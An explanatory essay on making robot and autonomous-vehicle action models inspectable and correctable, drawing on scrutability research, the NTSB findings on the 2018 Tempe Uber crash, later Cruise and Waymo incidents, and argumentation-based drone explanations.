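# Scrutability of robot behaviour: why people need to inspect, question and correct a robot's action models

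## What it means for a robot's actions to be scrutable

A system is scrutable if people can inspect, question and correct its workings. The term comes from research on software that adapts to its users, such as personalised newspapers and film recommenders, and roboticists have since adopted it. The part of a robot that most needs inspecting is its action model, which represents the robot's possible actions, the conditions under which each will work and the effects of each. If the model or the facts it relies on are wrong, the robot makes a mistaken movement, and a person watching can see the movement but not the error that caused it.

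### A robot at an empty shelf

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a drink. The robot drives to the kitchen shelf, raises its arm and stops because the shelf is empty. Somebody left the cup on the dining table after breakfast. The robot's wheels, arm and camera all work, but its stored location for the cup is out of date.

The action that failed might look like this:

```
fetch cup (from place P)
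  preconditions:  robot at P;  cup on P;  gripper empty
  effects:        gripper holds cup;  cup no longer on P;
                  gripper no longer empty
```

A precondition is something that must be true before the robot can do the action. An effect is something the action makes true or false. A planner is a program that starts from the stored facts and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions whose effects lead to the goal. Here the stored facts were that the robot was in the hall, its gripper was empty and the cup was on the shelf. Only the shelf satisfied "cup on P", so the plan was to go to the shelf, fetch the cup, fill it at the tap and take it to the person. Every step follows from the facts. Driving to the shelf has no precondition about cups, so the robot reached the shelf before anything failed.

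To correct this, a person has to find "cup on shelf" and replace it with "cup on table". With the action and goal unchanged, the planner then produces a plan that goes via the table. If the person only deleted the false fact, the robot would have no plan. Removing the precondition would be worse, because the robot could then try to grasp a cup from any surface it was near. But if the robot had brought a dirty cup, the error would be in the action, which has no precondition about cleanliness, and changing the list of facts would not fix it.

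### From models of users to models of actions

The computer scientist Judy Kay studied a different kind of model, the user model, which *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) defines as "any individual, dynamic and explicit model the system holds about the user". In her example, Jane opens a personalised newspaper and wonders why it offers her a story about a Flipper film. To find out, she needs to see the value the model holds for her interest in such films and a record of how that value was derived. Perhaps she rated several animal films highly, or an online shop passed on her orders. Kay's strongest reason for giving users this information was that they should be able to feel in control.

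The record of where each fact came from matters at least as much for the robot. One correction is enough if "cup on shelf" came from a person who put the cup there last night, but if it came from a camera system that mistakes a vase for a cup, the system will add the false fact again after someone corrects it.

Kay's group also found that it is hard to get people to use such access. *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext* (2002) describes Tutor, a web-based teaching system in which students could see how their profile had shaped a page and could change the profile at any time. A follow-up paper, *How to give the user a sense of control*, reports that 113 students registered for a field trial and 29% of them explored the adaptive features. Of those, 27%, or about nine people, checked what the system had included or left out. The researchers then gave five participants a redesigned version and a worksheet.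 Three needed help to find the link that opened the explanation, and one could not work out how to get back to the profile and change it. The sample was tiny, and most participants coped well once they had found the explanation. But a robot's model of a house would probably be harder to inspect, because it holds thousands of facts, while Tutor's profile held only the answers to eight questions.

The emphasis on correction grew stronger in work on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, books or products. *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, 2007) distinguishes seven purposes that an explanation can serve. *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?* (Tintarev, 2023) presents a version of this list in which the purpose of scrutability is to "allow users to tell the system it is wrong". Transparency, trust and persuasiveness are among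 the other purposes, and an explanation can achieve one without another. Tintarev's lecture includes an experiment in which people guessed how a classifier had labelled search results on disputed topics. The choice of model and explanation affected how well they guessed, but they had no way to dispute a label.

*Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) describes a film recommender that lets users correct its model of their tastes. Each tag, such as "science fiction", has a weight that starts as the user's average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, for films with that tag. Pairs of tags also have weights. The program turns these weights into sentences, such as one saying that the user dislikes science fiction unless it is about space exploration. A user who disagrees can change the weight to 1 or −1, or remove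 the tag. The recommendations change at once because the program computes them from the same weights. In an ordinary recommender, the user would have to re-rate a long list of films.

Kay again paired looking with changing in *Creating personalized systems that people can scrutinize and control* (2012), written with Kummerfeld. In *Scrutability of Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2022), Jeromela proposed extending scrutability to assistants that act on their own initiative, which need a model of the user's surroundings as well as of the user. The idea extends further to robots, and the Scrutable Autonomous Systems project applied the term to unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles.

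When Jane corrects a newspaper's record of what she likes, the newspaper can simply accept the correction, because she is the best authority on her own tastes. No one has the same authority on where a cup is. A person who tells a robot that the cup is on the table may also be wrong, and the robot will move its arm based on that correction. A scrutable robot therefore needs a way to check corrections against its sensors and some limit on who may make them.

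### Transparency, explainability and legible motion

A transparent robot gives people information about how it works and what it is doing. In *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) define robot transparency as an always-on mechanism that reports the robot's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals. An explainable robot can give a person understandable reasons for a particular action. A robot's motion is legible if an observer can quickly work out the robot's goal from it.

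None of these includes correction. The robot in the kitchen could display "cup on shelf", and give it as the reason for its trip, without offering anyone a way to change it. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann found much the same division in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2021), where they analysed 222 papers by the questions that users ask. Work on transparency and explainability mostly treats users as people who receive information. Work on scrutability treats them as people who ask "How can I tell the system what I want?" and gives them controls, though this takes what Kay and Kummerfeld called "real effort". Eiband and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are loose. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) argues that users should see which factors caused an action and should have effective control, which is very close to scrutability,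 but calls this intelligibility. In *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), by contrast, scrutability means that an explanation corresponds exactly to the result it explains. An explanation that reports what actually produced the action, and not just a plausible story about it, is more usually called faithful.

Legible motion is the odd one out, since it works without words or access to any model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites work on it by Dragan and colleagues from 2013 onwards. The contrast is with predictable motion, which, as *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) puts it, is what a person would expect to see if they already knew the goal. Imagine two cups side by side. A straight reach towards the left one is short and predictable, but for most of its length it could be heading for either. If the arm swings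 out to the left early on, the path is longer and the goal is plain. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard measure:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing the path so far, and f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the path. A robot that moved legibly towards the empty shelf would give a bystander more time to call out that the cup isn't there, but the false fact would remain in the robot's model.

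### Three questions to ask of a robot

The definitions above suggest three things to ask of any particular robot:

1. Can a person read the model?
2. Does what they read drive the action?
3. Does changing it change the behaviour?

These questions are an informal working test. They most closely resemble the three aims that Balog and colleagues set for their recommender: to show users its model of their preferences, to represent its reasoning faithfully and to let users revise the model directly.

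People need to be able to understand the facts a robot has stored and to find the one they need quickly. A file of every stored fact is readable in principle, but the person in the kitchen needs to find the fact about the cup while they still want the drink.

The second question is needed because a robot can have a readable account of its behaviour that plays no part in producing that behaviour. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a large language model answering questions on a robot's behalf may make up its answers without logs of what the robot did and access to how it decided. The answer "I saw the cup on the shelf" sounds plausible even if the camera never pointed that way. Balog and colleagues make the same distinction between transparency, which gives an honest account, and justification, which need only be plausible.

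Changing the model is a goal in itself, but it also tests whether the model guides the robot's behaviour. If someone replaces "cup on shelf" with "cup on table" and the robot now drives to the table, the stored fact very probably guided its behaviour. If the robot goes back to the shelf, either the fact has no effect on its behaviour or the planner uses another copy. A fact can guide behaviour even when people cannot change it, for example because only the manufacturer can write to the memory where it is stored.

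### Ontologies and learned policies

How easily a robot passes this test depends a good deal on how its designers stored its knowledge. They can use an ontology, which is an explicit, machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules they obey. Each statement in an ontology has a subject, a predicate and an object.

| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
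| cup | is a kind of | container |
| cup 1 | is a | cup |
| cup 1 | is on | shelf 2 |
| shelf 2 | is in | the kitchen |

There might also be a rule that anything resting on a piece of furniture is in the same room as that furniture. From the last two statements and this rule, a reasoning program concludes that cup 1 is in the kitchen. Nobody entered that conclusion, and it can't usefully be corrected directly. The person has to change "cup 1 is on shelf 2", and the conclusion then changes too.

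The first statement and the rule would hold in any home, while the third holds in this one, for now. Strictly speaking, the general part is the ontology, and the particular facts are data expressed in its vocabulary. Designers often decide what the ontology must contain by writing competency questions, which should be answerable using the finished ontology. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) describes using this method to develop OntoBOT, a vocabulary for service robots and their tasks, actions and surroundings.

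*OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how such statements connect to preconditions and effects in a working planner for household tasks. A language model interprets the request, and a conventional planner selects the actions. When the robot picks a toothbrush out of a cabinet, the program adds the statement that the right hand holds the toothbrush and deletes the one that places it inside the cabinet. A rule gives any carried object the robot's location, so when the robot moves to the exercise room, the toothbrush's recorded location changes too. In one four-storey house, the reasoner expanded 2,908 entered statements to 19,394. Most of the statements in that collection were therefore inferred, and a person reading them could not correct them at the source.

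OntoPlan does well on the second question by design, because its planner takes its facts from the same collection that people and programs can query, and both use the same terms. The explicit model does not seem to reduce performance. In tests that checked each plan symbolically, without a physical robot, the system completed 89% of 150 tasks. The best competing method, which passed the scene to a language model as text, completed 27%. But the tests assumed a fully observed scene, with facts taken from the benchmark's annotations. They therefore did not cover cases where someone moves a cup without the robot seeing, which are common in a real kitchen.

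An explicit vocabulary also lets people record exactly what went wrong. In *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026) compare the facts a task requires with those a simulator reports or a neural network predicts, and keep an entry for each required fact that is missing. If a plate is near the stove but not in the region in front of it, the entry identifies the plate, the region and the relation that failed, whereas a numerical score would show only that the result was poor. For the robot at the shelf, the entry would be "cup on shelf: required, not observed", so a person would know to start looking there. Wang and colleagues worked only in simulation, where their full system succeeded on 8,526 of 10,030 tasks in one benchmark, but they did not measure how much of that success was due to the ontology.

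A learned policy stores its knowledge differently, in the numerical weights of a neural network trained to turn sensor readings and instructions into movements. The kind most used in household demonstrations is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. If the robot heads for the empty shelf because cups stood on shelves in most of its training examples, that tendency is spread over a very large number of weights, so there is no single "cup on shelf" entry to find and replace. A person can give a new instruction, or developers can train the network further, and either may work, but neither lets anyone see beforehand what was wrong.

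Learned policies still have advantages. A network that responds to the current camera image may turn towards the cup on the table as soon as the cup comes into view, because it doesn't rely on stored facts that may be out of date. An ontology also covers only what its designers thought to include, so if they left out cleanliness, the robot will keep bringing dirty cups.

### Who needs to look, and for what

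Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people videos of household robots at work and written reports of a robot's day, then asked what they would want to ask the robot. They collected 1,893 questions. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done. "Why" questions, which research on explanation usually focuses on, made up 9.8%, and participants rated them second-least important of the twelve categories. They cared most about how the robot would cope if something went wrong and how it made sure its actions were correct. Another 6.4% of the questions asked how the robot knew something, which is what a person would ask to find out where "cup on shelf" came from.

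Novices asked more about simple facts, while people who knew robots better asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made its decisions. However, only four of the hundred participants had ever programmed a robot, and all hundred were looking at a screen. Someone standing next to a robot that has just stopped in front of an empty shelf might well rank "why" questions higher.

An operator, who supervises a robot at work and steps in when needed, has to know what the robot is doing, what it will do next and which fact in its model to change, all in time to intervene. Operators also need to know roughly when the robot is likely to be wrong, so that they rely on it only where it is reliable. Researchers call this calibrated trust. A bystander has no training with the robot or authority over it, and mostly wants to know where it is going and whether it has detected them. Legible motion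 will often help a bystander more than a list of facts, and there are good reasons not to let bystanders edit the model.

Developers need the raw sensor readings and a trace of each decision to find out how the false fact got in. This information would be useless to most other people. Theodorou and colleagues cite research in which users without a technical background neither understood nor retained it, and recommend letting each user choose the level of detail, from a progress bar to the individual steps of the plan.

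After an accident, an investigator wants to know what the model contained when the robot acted. The model's current state cannot establish this, especially if someone has corrected it since. An operator who replaces "cup on shelf" with "cup on table" gets the drink, but the correction erases the evidence of what went wrong unless the robot keeps the old entry with its time and source.

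## The 2018 Tempe crash: what investigators found in a driverless car's model of the road

On 18 March 2018, a driverless test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators later worked out, in steps of a second or less, what the car's model of the road had contained as it approached her. The car was a Volvo XC90, driven by experimental software that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed and installed. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame.

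The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and until 1.2 seconds before the impact, every path it predicted for her left the car room to keep driving.

### The last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of North Mill Avenue, from the central median towards the right-hand kerb, at a place with no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

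| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | | Operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | Lidar detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car is about 243 feet from the point of impact |
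| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| about 1 | | | Operator looks up |
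| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly beforehand, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Uber designed the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software held off braking for that second in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun.

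If the hazard was still there after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

### How the class fixed the prediction

The software sorted the objects it detected into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. It usually assigned each object a goal based on its class, meaning the movement typical of that kind of object. For instance, a vehicle in a travel lane generally had the goal of following the lane in the direction of traffic. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history, the series of places where it had already detected the object, to generate possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

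Continuing at 44 mph therefore had something like a precondition that no other object's predicted path crossed the car's. The precondition was sensible, but the predictions that satisfied it were wrong.

The software's path predictions were wrong largely because it stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. For example, if two readings a second apart put an object 15 feet and then 20 feet from the median (these numbers are invented), it is moving away at five feet per second, whatever it is, and will be 35 feet away in three more seconds. The second reading alone isn't enough to calculate a speed. The software had roughly this problem each time it reclassified Herzberg, and until the last reclassification it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software assumed she had the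 goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

This was partly a sensing problem. The software failed to recognise a person, and the NTSB accepts that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. But the sensors had detected her at 350 feet, and the software's categories made the uncertainty about what she was much more dangerous than necessary. The class "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that an unknown object would stay still. None of the four classes was a good fit for someone walking beside a bicycle.

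Even a correct classification would have helped only if the software had kept it. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that one would cross the road only from their measured velocity, and only while it continued to detect them and classify them as a pedestrian.

This fault is closer to the household robot's dirty cup than to its misplaced one, because correcting the label on this one object would have left the same rules in place for the next person to cross. People at Uber knew what the model lacked. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians on test drives. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

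Uber later changed the rules so that its software can give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself. The new version also classified her correctly, so we can't tell from the result how much the new prediction rules contributed.

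### What the operator could see and change

The operator had very little access to any of this. According to the NTSB, the tablet in front of her showed the route and the car's movement. She could use it to tag an event outside, an unusual action by the software or a problem with the equipment, but tags were for later review and did not change what the car was doing. She could take control at any time by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob, but she could not tell the software that the "vehicle" ahead was a woman with a bicycle. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not over a misclassification alone.

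Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, each car had a second person in the passenger seat, who followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unexpected. Uber then merged the two jobs because it thought the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. The change also let it run more cars.

The operator probably would not have read a better display that night. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up for five seconds. The car gave its only warning 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

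The operator could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. Four days after the crash, a police officer in the same car, under the same lighting, could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so 637 feet probably overstates how far away the operator could have seen Herzberg. But the NTSB also found that nothing had blocked the operator's view of Herzberg at any point after the sensors detected her.

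### What the logs let investigators reconstruct

The driving system had recorded when it detected Herzberg, the classes and paths it assigned to her, and the actions it planned and carried out. Uber played the data back at the NTSB's request, and investigators used it to build their timeline. US federal guidance at the time encouraged developers to address data recording but did not require it, whereas some later European rules did.

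The tablet's data showed that the operator had not touched it just before the crash, although she told investigators that she had been using it. The forward-facing video was also misleading. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact, which could suggest that no driver would have seen her in time, but NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour as the crash found that visibility was considerably better than the video implied.

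The logs are also good evidence that the recorded predictions guided the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted a static object partly in the car's lane and planned a path around it. At 1.2 seconds, the prediction changed, the plan became impossible and the braking delay began. The software's response changed with its prediction, which fits Uber's description of the design.

The NTSB confirmed the car's speed and movement against Volvo's own recorders, but it had to rely on Uber's data for the classes and predictions. The agency's table also omits some of the factors used to predict paths.

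More importantly, the log records which class the software chose but not why. The NTSB is slightly inconsistent about why the software never chose "pedestrian". In one passage it attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, and in another it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. If the location affected the class as well as the prediction, the categories had a more basic fault than the missing goal.

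### Would better brakes or an attentive operator have mattered more?

One could argue that the focus on the model is misplaced, because an operator who was watching the road or an ordinary automatic braking system would probably have saved Herzberg without anyone having to read the model's list of classes.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also named contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds, the car would have stopped before reaching her.

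The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes. Uber's software deactivated them whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its automatic brakes avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, had similar results. The standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

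The reply seems right about that evening. An operator who was watching her phone would not have read a display of object classes, and an attentive one would have done better to watch the road than read labels that changed several times in about a second.

It is less convincing about how to prevent the next crash. Volvo's braking system also relied on a model, since it had to detect a pedestrian and predict a collision. It activated 1.4 seconds before impact in the simulation, while Uber's revised software began braking more than four seconds before impact, which leaves much more room for error. As for attention, the NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as its failures become rarer. Uber nevertheless relied on the operator to respond during the one second in which its software delayed braking.

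A readable model would have been most useful during the months of testing before the crash. Anyone who knew that operators kept encountering jaywalkers, and who could see that the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, had good reason to change that rule. Uber's engineers had written the rules and could presumably read them, but someone also had to be responsible for checking them. The NTSB found that the company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

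### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Uber's software wrongly predicted where Herzberg was going, whereas a driverless taxi in San Francisco misjudged where a pedestrian already was. The taxi was run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at about 18.6 mph, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

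Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the collision by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Exponent concluded that the taxi may not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. It traced the dragging to the software's estimate of where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors that the collision detector relied on, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore registered a side impact and began to pull over, when it should have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Classification did not contribute this time, because the rules for responding to a collision treated pedestrians and unclassified objects alike.

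The published version gives the timeline and these conclusions, but Cruise redacted many of the technical pages to protect confidential business information, including much of the description of how the software detects a collision and chooses its response. Exponent's analysis came with a law firm's review of Cruise's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the review left out GM's internal discussions. According to the review, Cruise staff briefed officials the day after the collision and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but in most of the meetings they did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the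 company had not disclosed the dragging.

Press accounts of Waymo's problems in 2026 give much less detail about what went on inside the cars. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless taxis in June after cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) described the fault as an inability to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways.

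On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving. Three cars had entered an active construction closure, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The department said the problem had persisted despite corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. It also filed two more recalls, one of them for a fault involving closed freeway lanes. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company said it knew of no collisions or injuries from that fault and was still developing a remedy.

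A failure to recognise a construction zone could mean that the software missed the cones, detected but misclassified them, or registered the closure and still planned a path through it. Each fault would need a different correction, and the public descriptions don't show which one Waymo tried after the incidents in May, or why its cars kept entering closed lanes.

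## Operators questioning unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles

The operator in Tempe could see the car's route on a tablet, but she could not ask the software why it was keeping its speed. Two research groups in Scotland have built systems that let operators of unmanned vehicles ask such questions. The Scrutable Autonomous Systems project (SAsSy) at the University of Aberdeen made a program that answers "why?" and "why not?" from the same rules it uses to choose the next action. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh worked with the company SeeByte on MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles. MIRIAM takes its explanations from an expert's commentary on how the vehicles behave, and this commentary is not used to control them.

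### Why the drone chose airfield B

SAsSy ran from 2012 to 2016 and kept Kay's idea that people should be able to correct a system as well as inspect it. *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* (Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the approach with a drone that has to photograph an area and then land, normally at its base. If it can't reach the base safely, it can use airfield A or airfield B. The operator sees each action before the drone carries it out. At some levels of autonomy the operator must confirm the action, and at others the drone goes ahead unless the operator objects.

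After the drone has taken its photographs, the operator's screen shows its next action, flying to airfield B. The operator expected it to fly to base, asks why the system rejected that, and learns that a malfunction requires the drone to land immediately. The operator then asks about airfield A and learns that low visibility there rules out a visual landing. But a drone can also land automatically, so the operator asks why the system rejected that option. The system had detected no instrument landing system (radio equipment that guides an aircraft down to the runway) at airfield A.

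These are contrastive explanations, which answer "why this and not that?" The program wrote them in basic English but couldn't read English, so the operator had to ask questions using the symbols in its rules, such as "flyToBase" for the base and "alpA" for an automated landing at airfield A. The second-to-last answer had mentioned only visual landings, so an operator who did not already know the symbol "alpA" might not have asked the last question, and would not have found out that the drone would have gone to airfield A if it had detected a landing system.

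### From rules to accepted arguments

SAsSy stored its knowledge as strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which are usually true but can be overridden by other information. Caminada and colleagues print one of the drone's rules, "lvA --> -vlpA", which means that if visibility is low at airfield A, a visual landing there is not possible. An arrow made with hyphens marks a strict rule, one made with equals signs marks a defeasible rule, and a minus sign means "not". The other rules below are reconstructed from the system's answers.

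```
malfunction  -->  -flyToBase
lvA          -->  -vlpA
noSystemA    ==>  -alpA
             ==>  vlpA
             ==>  alpA
             ==>  flyToBase
vlpA         ==>  flyToAirfieldA
alpA         ==>  flyToAirfieldA
             ==>  flyToAirfieldB
```

A rule with nothing on the left is a default, which holds unless something overrides it. The system has three facts about the current situation: there is a malfunction, visibility at airfield A is low, and it has detected no landing system there.

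An argument is a chain of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or any step leading to it. When two arguments contradict each other, a ranking of the rules can decide which attack counts. Strict rules outrank defeasible ones. In the example, suppose that evidence about an airfield outranks a default about it, and that the designers ranked the base above airfield A, and A above B. Since the drone can fly to only one place, an argument for a higher-ranked destination attacks the arguments for lower-ranked ones.

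| Argument | Reasoning | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The drone normally lands at base, so it should fly there | A by sight, A by instruments, B |
| Malfunction | The drone has to land immediately, so it should not fly to base | Base |
| A by sight | A visual landing at A is normally possible, so the drone should fly there | B |
| Low visibility | Visibility at A is low, so a visual landing is not possible | A by sight |
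| A by instruments | An automated landing at A is normally possible, so the drone should fly there | B |
| No landing system | The drone has detected no landing system at A, so an automated landing is not possible | A by instruments |
| B | The drone can land at B, so it should fly there | |

The program now needs a method, called a semantics, for deciding which arguments to accept. SAsSy mainly used grounded semantics, which is cautious. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, and rejects every argument that those attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments are undecided. The result is the same whatever order the program works in.

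In mathematical terms, let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends, meaning that for every attacker of the argument, something in S attacks that attacker. The grounded set is what you reach by applying F again and again, starting from the empty set:

F(∅) = {Malfunction, Low visibility, No landing system}

F(F(∅)) = {Malfunction, Low visibility, No landing system, B}

Applying F a third time adds nothing. No argument attacks the three in the first line, so the program accepts them and rejects Base, A by sight and A by instruments. Those were the only arguments against B, so the program also accepts B, and the drone heads for airfield B.

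Each time, the operator asked about something the program had rejected, and the answer gave the accepted argument that defeated it. The answers are therefore part of the calculation that chose the airfield. Without the malfunction, for example, no argument would have attacked Base, and the drone would have flown home.

### Telling the drone that the landing system works

Now suppose that the operator has spoken to the staff at airfield A and knows that its landing system works. The operator adds this fact, which creates an eighth argument, Working system. It attacks No landing system, and we can assume that a direct report outranks an inference from the failure to detect something. The calculation becomes:

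F(∅) = {Malfunction, Low visibility, Working system}

F(F(∅)) = {Malfunction, Low visibility, Working system, A by instruments}

The program now rejects "No landing system", so no objection remains to the argument "A by instruments". That argument attacks B, so the drone turns towards airfield A. Visibility there is still low, so the program still rejects a visual landing.

The result depends on the ranking. If the operator's report and the drone's failed detection ranked equally, each would attack the other and the program would accept neither. That would leave A by instruments undecided, along with B, which A by instruments attacks. The program would accept only Malfunction and Low visibility, so the system would have no destination to recommend for a drone that has to land immediately. A less cautious method, preferred semantics, would find two acceptable sets of arguments, one for each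 airfield, but the system would still need another way to choose between them.

SAsSy ranked its rules partly to avoid deadlocks like this. But if the operator's reports always take priority, a mistaken operator can send a damaged drone to an airfield where it cannot land.

Deleting a fact can be risky too. If the operator only deleted the record that the drone had detected no landing system, the drone would also turn towards airfield A, because nothing would then contradict its default assumption that automated landings are normally possible. Unlike the household robot, which was left without a plan when someone deleted the false location of the cup, the drone would have a plan but no evidence that it could land.

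Tintarev and Kutlak (2014), in *SAsSy*, show corrections in a simpler setting, a delivery from Edinburgh to Inverness. The driver asks why the system rejected the direct road to Perth, and the system answers that the route through Stirling is faster because traffic is very slow. When the driver asks why traffic is slow, the system cites an accident on the bridge. The driver knows that the accident is no longer causing delays and deletes it, and the system recommends the direct road again. In another exchange, the system rejects a bridge with a 10-ton limit because it has recorded the vehicle's weight as 15 tons, and the driver replaces that figure with 5.

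The driver could also override the recommendation and take the other road. Tintarev and Kutlak point out that this is a poor solution if the situation is likely to recur, because the driver would have to override the system every time.

### What the Aberdeen group built and tested

The drone demonstrator displayed the plan as a graph, built the arguments and translated them into English. Caminada and colleagues assumed that a plan with several branches already existed, and used arguments to choose between the branches while the plan was under way. The program could therefore explain why it chose airfield B over airfield A, but not why the plan included only three places to land. In 2014, the group was still working to extend the method to making and revising plans.

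Oren, van Deemter and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Argument-Based Plan Explanation*, describe a later version of the prototype, which let users add and delete facts during the dialogue. They also give another drone example, in which the drone can either use its reserve fuel to reach a distant runway or land on a nearer one that is dangerously short for the weight it is carrying. The designers ranked using the reserve above landing on the short runway, so the drone chooses the distant one.

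Even for this small problem, the program builds fourteen arguments from six rules, partly because it can also use strict rules in reverse. If landing on the distant runway always uses reserve fuel, then a drone that uses no reserve fuel has not landed there. A person would struggle to read all fourteen arguments and the attacks between them. In a dialogue, the operator sees only the arguments that bear on the question and can stop once an answer satisfies them.

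However, the dialogue cannot explain the ranking. The operator can find out that the short runway is unsuitable, but not that the designers chose to risk running low on fuel rather than a bad landing. An operator might well want to question that decision more than any of the facts. The system also cannot represent time, which matters when weather information may be an hour old.

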